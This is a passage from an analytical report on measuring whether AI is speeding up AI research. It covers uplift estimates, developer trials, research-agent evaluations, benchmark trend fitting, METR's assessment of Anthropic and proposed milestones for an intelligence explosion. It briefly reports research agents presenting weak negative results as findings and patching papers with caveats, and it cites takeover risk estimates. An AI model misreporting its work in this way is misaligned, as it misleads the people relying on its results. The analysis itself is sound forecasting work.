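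The formula assumes a certain degree to which code can substitute for other work, but Kwa found that this assumption hardly changes the estimated uplift once the eightfold rise is known. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time to other work, so they could merge eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, which gives an uplift of 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, so a 4.2-fold gain per hour is enough to explain the rise, and the uplift is 3.07.

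The narrow range makes the result look more certain than it is, because Kwa fixes β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding, at half. He does this for simplicity and says half is roughly the median of what people consider reasonable. The formula gives 1.9 if the share was 30 per cent and 4.3 if it was 70 per cent.

The model also counts every line of code as equally useful. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up work on low-stakes code more than on high-stakes code, the estimated uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. Data from ten developers in one of METR's experiments suggest that they wrote about 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Correcting for that as well lowers the estimate to about 2. Researchers may also now build things they would never have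 bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another.

Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5. This counts only the effect of coding agents, and any help AI gives with other work would raise it. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Anthropic could settle part of this disagreement by measuring how much code its engineers now need for a given function.

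A company's AI progress depends on compute as well as labour, so an uplift of 2.5 for researchers would make it less than 2.5 times as fast. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall speedup is the labour uplift raised to the power of 0.55. By this formula, an uplift of 2.8 makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5 doubles its pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 5. Anthropic has claimed that it would take roughly ten times the uplift the company observes. Redwood Research interprets this as an uplift of about 40, which it finds very hard to believe.

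This disagreement matters more than the precision of any survey. If researchers are four times as productive, Greenblatt's formula implies that progress is already more than twice as fast, while on Anthropic's view its speed is not close to doubling.

### Self-reports and experiments

The fourfold figure is the median answer from a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026. The poll asked how much more they produced with the model Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true increase was somewhat lower.

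A randomised trial by METR gives good reason to doubt such answers. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), yet the developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap of about 40 percentage points between the believed and measured effects still matters to anyone running a survey.

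METR (2026) tried to update the result with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, starting in August 2025. The ten developers from the original trial took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI (range 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less time (range 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both ranges are consistent with AI having no effect.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they withheld some tasks for the same reason, and one developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers too.

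Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74. If the developer leaves the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of an experiment, it measures only the other eight, which fall from 80 hours to 72. The measured saving is then 10 per cent, when the true saving is 26 per cent. This bias grows as AI improves, because developers have more reason to leave out tasks they might have to do without it.

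In early 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked separately about speed and value, because someone might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may add little to the project. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of the gain in value were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

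The value figures are closer to what is needed to model the feedback loop, but they are opinions. Respondents estimated their gain a year earlier, in March 2025, at 1.3 times, when METR's trial was recording a slowdown. The two groups were different, so this doesn't prove the respondents were wrong. METR also examined seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value.

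OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the remaining 60 per cent would need an uplift of about 1.7 to produce as much as the full team would without agents. That is within METR's range and well below four. But the question is hypothetical, and the implied uplift is smaller if colleagues duplicate one another's work.

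### Choosing experiments and answering open questions

Productivity figures are weak evidence of whether AI could do the part of research that people still do themselves. Two evaluations from the second half of 2026 tested this more directly, and their results seem at first to conflict.

*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark published in October, tests how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them when somebody else has chosen the problem. It separates these skills from writing the code, so that a model can't score well just by being a better programmer. For comparison, 24 human experts worked on the eight tasks under the same budgets as the models. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models tested, and beat the expert baseline with a budget of 40 hours on a single chip. The benchmark's measure of how efficiently models use experimental compute doubled every 14 months until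 December 2025, and has doubled every three months since then.

The benchmark results are important evidence on whether scarce compute would stall the feedback loop, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. But the tasks are small and easy to score, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. The models also made their progress by tuning and adjusting rather than through new ideas.

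In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credit for experiments and full web access. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

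They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their proposed directions were close to the human authors'. But the agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

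The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human authors later pointed out, so the agents knew about them. They responded by adding caveats to the text, although the study needed to be redesigned.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Both models are older than Opus 5.5, so the tests can't show how today's best systems would do. The more recent *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two in its title, met the standard expected of an employee on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

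The age of the models may explain some of the difference between the two evaluations, but the tasks differ too. In TasteVal a score shows whether an experiment helped. In the shadow evaluations the agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question and notice when they didn't have it. AI agents do extremely well when a score is available. In one Anthropic project, two researchers spent a week on a problem in AI supervision and closed 23 per cent of the gap between a weak result and the best achievable one, while Claude agents closed 97 per cent for about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

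There is less evidence about models' judgement on research that has no score. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. The best model five months earlier reached 51 per cent. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Because Anthropic picked the 129 moments for the researcher's mistakes, the improvement from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than the 64 per cent itself.

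Experts often disagree about what good judgement is, which limits any test of it. Anthropic built a separate benchmark, TASTE, from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, a model must pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other human researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77 per cent of the time, so a model that scored 80 per cent might be no better a judge than one that scored 75.

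OpenAI asked its staff where their ideas had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are a few people's recollections, and credit for an idea is hard to divide even between two people. But a company could ask the same question after every release to track where ideas come from, which counts of code and agent hours don't measure.

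## Telling a lasting acceleration from a temporary jump

If AI help is speeding up research, the resulting models should be improving faster too. METR looked for this in Anthropic's private records. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the company's progress at about twice its earlier rate. The speed-up is probably real, though it may be smaller than twofold. It is much less certain what caused it and whether the rate will keep rising.

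### How benchmark scores become a trend

A single benchmark covers only part of the history of AI. Early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100 per cent, and neither group's scores show how fast models are improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks by giving each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. The expected score depends on the gap between them:

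score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here, a sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the scores at once. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still get comparable values, as long as other models link the benchmarks they took.

Suppose a is 0.11. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and models 10, 20 and 30 points better score 75, 90 and 96 per cent. Because the curve flattens near the top, misjudging a score by one percentage point moves the capability estimate by about 2.4 points at 96 per cent, compared with about 0.4 points in the middle of the range. An index needs a steady supply of harder tests to avoid this. Anthropic's benchmarks are running out of room to measure further gains, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is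 Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The pace of progress is the slope of the line through the best models' scores. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates it at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. An analyst can look for such a change by fitting one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, trying different dividing dates, and keeping the date that fits best. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the better fit is evidence of a change only if the improvement is bigger than random scatter would produce.

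The 2024 break coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested several curves against four measures of capability. Across three of them, two separate lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Other curves fitted individual measures nearly as well, and the fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Most people now accept that there was a break, but the evidence for it depends somewhat on the choice of test.

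### How long a doubled slope takes to show

To illustrate the delay, suppose an index has been rising by 15.7 points a year, its slope doubles overnight, and individual models scatter by about 3 points around the trend. That scatter is realistic, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4.

Doubling the slope adds 1.3 points a month. After about 4.6 months the extra gain reaches 6 points, which is twice the scatter and unlikely to be due to chance. If the slope rose by only 30 per cent, the same test would take more than 15 months.

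Unfortunately, a single unusually good model can produce the same 6 points without any change in the slope.

| Months since the change | Extra points if the slope doubled | Extra points after a one-off jump of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.6 | 6 | 6 |
| 9.2 | 12 | 6 |

A lasting acceleration and a temporary jump are hardest to tell apart at 4.6 months, just when an observer first has good evidence that something has changed. They don't differ by twice the scatter until about the ninth month. Averaging over several models would shorten the wait, but a company may release only a few frontier models in that time.

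### Claude Mythos Preview and the choice of break

This problem arose in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had fitted a line to the scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year on its own version of the index. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, equivalent to five months of progress at the old pace. Claude Opus 4.7, released afterwards, scored only about one point above the line.

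The estimated speed-up in progress depends on when the faster trend began. *Over eight months of progress in two* calculated it for two starting points. If the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, progress became 1.86 times as fast. If it began one model later, with Opus 4.6, progress became 4.28 times as fast, rising from 15.7 points a year to about 67. The later start gives a higher rate because it spreads the jump over fewer months. For example, a 10-point gain is a rate of 24 points a year if it took five months, and 60 points a year if it took two.

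Anthropic said at the time that the gains it could identify came from human research. The people involved said in interviews with Anthropic that the AI models then available had given them no significant help, though Anthropic admitted that it couldn't substantiate this publicly. Leaked material suggested another cause, that Mythos belonged to a new tier of models larger than the Opus line. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cautioned that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an increase in compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain.

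Later models have ruled out the most dramatic reading. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores and found a slope of 27 to 29 points a year for the company's largest recent models. That is a large increase, but far below 67. Extending the line from Opus 4.6 through Mythos would have overestimated the following year's progress by a factor of more than two.

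### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. Its staff saw benchmark results for unreleased models and records of training compute, headcount and AI use.

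METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

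The technical documentation for Haiku 5.5, an earlier release, gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. Three newer, unreleased models raised it to 1.9 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). According to The Indian Express, these were Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and their training ended in July, August–September and September–October respectively.

The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the trend than for the extra 0.2. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone were compatible with a jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. With the internal models added, a jump alone no longer fits, but a jump combined with a smaller change of pace still does. When dprkay allowed for a jump at Mythos, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. It was 1.69 times if the change began ten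 weeks after an early version of Mythos became available, to give researchers time to use it.

The difference between 1.6 and 1.9 therefore depends on how much of the gain is assigned to one model, and both figures are well above 1. An outsider relying on released models would have had a much weaker case for any lasting change.

### Ruling out training compute

Anthropic was using more compute than before, but METR was confident that this didn't explain the acceleration. More compute would explain it only if compute had grown faster than it used to. Index scores rise by a roughly fixed number of points each time training compute multiplies by a given amount, so compute that grows at a steady exponential rate adds about the same number of points every year. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have to grow sixteenfold a year to add twice as many. METR concluded that faster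 growth wasn't the cause after seeing Anthropic's compute records for the main kinds of training, but the public can't check those figures.

This finding is about the trend, so one model could still have had an unusually large training run. If Mythos used much more compute than the models around it, that could explain the jump without explaining the steeper slope that followed.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined capability scores with compute figures and found that developers need about a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. Outsiders usually have to estimate how much compute went into a new model. If they overestimate it, they will attribute gains from better methods to extra compute, and so understate software progress.

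Better algorithms can also come from human researchers, though. A company with more chips for experiments may find improvements sooner even if people design every experiment. Showing that training compute did not grow faster does not rule this out.

### The 80 per cent attributed to AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution. METR stressed that the estimate was very uncertain and that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the steeper trend began.

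Much of the evidence for this number is missing from the public version. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The assessors could publish their main conclusions and say when a conclusion depended on removed material. In informal polls, staff reported being up to 12 times as productive with the latest internal model, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

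The assessors' judgement is still worth taking seriously. They had expected diminishing returns to make a marked acceleration unlikely, and most of them changed their minds after seeing the data. Mowshowitz thinks they should have been less surprised, but evidence that persuades people who expected the opposite usually deserves more weight than evidence that confirms existing beliefs.

Even if Anthropic published everything, readers might not all reach the same conclusion. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety work and making models more capable.

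METR's second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows why delays in measuring acceleration matter. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated how much progress was accelerating. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. That conclusion appeared in November, nearly four months after mid-July.

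### Other causes of a steeper line

A jump caused by a bigger model should raise one product line and leave the others on the old trend. This happened at first, when Mythos was far above the old trend and Opus 4.7 stayed close to it. The Opus line has since risen faster than the Mythos line, at about 35 points a year by dprkay's estimate. That could be a temporary catch-up, because developers can train a smaller model on a larger one's answers. If so, the smaller models should improve more slowly as they approach the larger ones. If AI help is improving the research, both lines should keep rising steeply after they meet.

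Tuning models to benchmarks is harder to rule out from index scores alone. Anthropic may work harder on the abilities its own tests measure, and its scores would then rise faster than results on tests it had never seen. The clearest check would be for independent evaluators to run old and new models on secret problems written after training ended. A speed-up in real work would also be evidence against tuning.

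Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that models are improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. Between June and October 2026, the length of research task that OpenAI's models could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks implied. This is a good reason to doubt that index points translate directly into research ability, but it is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which has published less of this kind of data. Four months is also a short period for estimating a trend. METR acknowledges that an index built on easily checked tasks may exaggerate progress, but says that index growth has sometimes understated the growth in models' practical impact.

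METR says its estimate of 1.9 could also be too high because the baseline included an unusually slow period between 2023 and 2025. A runner who takes 60 minutes over a course while injured and 30 minutes after recovering hasn't become twice as good a runner. Comparing Anthropic with other developers, or with a longer stretch of its own history, would help to reveal a slow baseline, because the speed-up would shrink in the broader comparison. The estimate did fall to 1.4 when all developers were included, which METR suggests could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

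nostalgebraist (2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, makes this into a more specific objection. The 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's, and it came with large-scale training by reward on reasoning problems. Anthropic's models showed no such break in 2024. Their slope roughly doubled in late 2025 instead, and each company's trend looks like a straight line before and after its own break. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the benefit of reasoning training a year or more after OpenAI did.

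I expect this rival explanation to account for more of the start of the acceleration than the others do, and METR's caution about late 2025 is compatible with it.

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* argues that a single breakthrough, a hiring spree or a new supply of data might have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. This argument is less convincing about the following year, because it does less to rule out a new training method that a company can keep scaling up, as OpenAI's experience after 2024 shows.

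OpenAI's next few models could help distinguish the two explanations. Its researchers also rely heavily on AI agents, so if AI help is the main cause, OpenAI's trend should steepen again without another new training method. If the trend stays straight, nostalgebraist's explanation becomes more likely.

### Faster time horizons since 2024

Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up before AI agents could do much research. Between 2019 and 2024, the length of software task that the best models could complete doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* later put growth at tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives a similar doubling time of three to four months for the stricter 80 per cent horizon since 2024, with the caveats that this was estimated by eye and that growth may have slowed with the latest models.

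The estimated size of the acceleration depends on the period studied. Epoch AI fitted a trend with a break in October 2024 and estimated an acceleration of only 40 per cent, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. Whichever estimate is closer to the truth, much of the acceleration came when coding agents were still too weak to be a likely cause. So a large and fairly long-lived acceleration can happen without a strong feedback loop.

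The acceleration may also end. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that if the gains come from rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, that scaling probably can't continue for much more than a year. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of a developer's compute, its share can't double again, so further growth has to come from more chips or better methods. Progress might then return to roughly its pre-2024 pace.

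In principle, researchers could check Anthropic's index against time horizons. If a doubled slope halves the doubling time, horizons that had been doubling every three to four months should now double in less than two. But METR's tasks are too short to measure the best models reliably. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so this check is becoming less useful as the need for it grows.

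### Why a doubled rate is not yet self-sustaining

Acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue without growth in outside inputs, but Anthropic's inputs were growing throughout. It was using more compute, two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Anyone modelling the loop would have to subtract the contributions of compute and hiring to determine what the AI systems had achieved alone.

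A speed-up can also last even if the loop is too weak to accelerate progress further. Anthropic could keep gaining about 29 index points a year without speeding up again, like the invented developer Larkfield, whose pace doubled once and then held steady.

Showing that the loop is self-sustaining would take at least one more increase in the slope. If the index rose at 29 points a year, then 40, then 55, while staff and compute grew no faster than before, the case would be much stronger. Some evidence hints at such a pattern. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently, but concedes that noise could explain the difference. METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further.

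METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information, and it has little confidence in its current view. An accident might provide better evidence about the cause of an acceleration than another year of ordinary growth. For example, if a shipment of chips arrived six months late and a developer's models still improved at an increasing rate, growth in compute would be a much less plausible explanation for the acceleration.

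## Milestones written down before the event

Well before METR measured a doubled pace at Anthropic, several people and companies had written down what would count as a milestone on the way to an intelligence explosion. A useful criterion is clear enough that opponents would agree on whether AI had met it, relies on data that outsiders can see, and is met while there is still time to act. Every criterion proposed so far falls short on at least one of these counts, most often timing or access to data.

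### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that no event would make everyone agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near. AGI usually means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He based the fire alarm comparison on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky attributed this to fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it gets people out because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

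Yudkowsky doubts that AI will produce a signal like that. Even inventors misjudge how close they are to success. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. People who know less than the leading team will be even more surprised. Milestones also seem less significant once AI passes them, because people conclude that the task was easier than they had thought. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned more about chess than about general intelligence.

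One reader's comment on the essay shows why even a perfect forecaster might give no warning. If you roll a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, you should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. This analogy fits a breakthrough that could happen at any time better than it fits a feedback loop, because each turn of the loop leaves evidence of how fast it is going.

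One milestone has since turned out much as Yudkowsky would have predicted. In *Grant Sanderson*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls asking Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad wouldn't simply be AGI. Sanderson replied that it would be one more benchmark. An OpenAI model reached gold-medal level in 2025, and this did prove to be another benchmark rather than AGI.

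Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, replied that even fire alarms don't work the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. Grace thinks concern usually spreads without any single decisive event, as evidence builds up and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for others to follow. Grace therefore recommends that anyone who wants an alarm build one by choosing benchmarks that need little subjective judgement, getting authorities to agree beforehand on the right precautions, and publishing how far away each benchmark is.

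METR's November report had roughly the effect to be expected from Grace's account. It led several prominent forecasters to shift their estimates by years, but others hardly changed their views, and no authority had agreed in advance how to respond if the pace doubled.

### Christiano's doubling test

Under the test Paul Christiano proposed in 2018, a takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent today.

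A fast takeoff would break a very old pattern, in which world output doubles over a given period only after it has doubled over a period four times as long. AI Impacts, in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), searched estimates of past world output for exceptions. The clearest was between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years although it had never before doubled in four thousand. The only other likely exception was earlier, around the start of agriculture, and the data for both are sparse.

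Whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast can depend on a fairly small difference in growth. In an example from a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, AI output triples every year and is simply added to human output. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people do to producing three times as much, raising the total from 2 units to 4. Over the previous four years the total rose from just over 1 unit to 2, and a little human growth completes that doubling, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only half as much as people. Total output has grown by little more than half over the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast.

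Christiano's test is clear, and anyone can apply it to public statistics, but its result could come too late. A four-year doubling that began today would not finish until the end of 2030. In Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, and says that AI has moved much faster than he anticipated. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

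Suppose world output doubled during 2028. For the takeoff to count as slow, output would normally need to have doubled between the start of 2024 and the end of 2027. If it grew by 3 per cent in each of the first three years, it would have to grow by more than 80 per cent in 2027. Christiano's test would therefore almost certainly show a fast takeoff, but only after the 2028 doubling. Humans could also lose control of AI while world output was still growing at its usual rate. The test can be used to settle an argument about how the change happened, which is what Christiano proposed it for, but it gives no advance warning.

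### The AI 2027 ladder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called "AI 2027" in April 2025. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, AI agents become good enough at coding in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. In the scenario, AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. A forecast published with the scenario divides this progression into four steps and gives each a multiplier for how much faster research on algorithms would go than with human researchers alone.

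| Step | What the AI can do | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The work of a company's best programmers, faster and more cheaply | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The work of the best human AI researchers, faster and more cheaply | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research far better than any human's | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | Almost every intellectual task far better than any human | 2,000 times |

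Attaching a speed to each ability makes the ladder easier to prove wrong. If AI took over all of a company's coding but research only doubled in speed, the first ability would have arrived without the predicted speedup, and that part of the forecast would have failed. The top of the ladder is less useful as a warning. At 2,000 times the human pace, one day would bring more than five years of progress, so nobody could confirm that step before its consequences arrived.

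The group has since defined its milestones by what a company would prefer. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, say that an Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. For the next step, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, ask whether a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human team without any AI. Both criteria are clear, but no company has to make either choice. It could prefer the AI and still keep every engineer, because having both is better than having one. Outsiders would see no layoffs, and even the company's managers could only give an opinion about a hypothetical choice.

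### Nineteen months of revisions

Kokotajlo said around the turn of 2026 that the group's timelines had extended past 2027 even when it published the scenario, and that they had since lengthened to "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The group's new model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model did, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February the group estimated that progress had been about two thirds as fast as in the scenario.

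Then the dates moved earlier again. In April Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than the group had thought, and partly because he had lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need. He lowered it from three years of human work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He was entitled to change his mind, but setting criteria in advance should prevent people from lowering a requirement after seeing a new model. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) considered it unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponded to full automation of coding, and they now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

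The biggest change came in November. All the members who wrote the update now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030. The biggest single reason for the change was METR's report. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. This is roughly the doubled pace divided by 1.2, the pace without AI's share of the gain.

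In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent. Either something improbable happened or the model was wrong, and the group is now looking for the error. The 1.7 figure could also be too high. METR said it would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3, which by the same arithmetic would make AI's contribution about 1.2.

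Lifland and colleagues also estimate the date in several other ways, most of which give a date between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. Many of these estimates extrapolate from data about the same company over the same few months, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that the dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He points out that small changes in the rate of acceleration can change the date substantially.

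### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Company thresholds differ from forecasts because companies attach commitments to them. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which applies if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. The 2025 version of the policy set the required speed-up at two years of progress, measured at the average pace of 2018–2024, in one year.

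Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as concluding, from the November report and Anthropic's policy, that AI progress already appeared to have crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones.

Counting expected speed-ups makes the threshold much more useful as a warning, since a company doesn't have to wait for the acceleration to finish. But it also makes the result depend on the company's own forecast, which is even harder for outsiders to check than its past progress. A company could avoid the threshold by lowering its forecast. The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared Anthropic's pace with the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, so its finding of a doubling doesn't directly show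 whether progress has doubled relative to 2018–2024.

METR had already found problems with how Anthropic assessed these risks. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued, based partly on a staff survey, that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR objected that the survey was small, offered too few answer options and framed its questions badly. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

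METR's most important criticism was that the argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI had fully automated research. Nine months later, METR reported such an acceleration while people were still directing the work.

### OpenAI's intern and its self-improvement category

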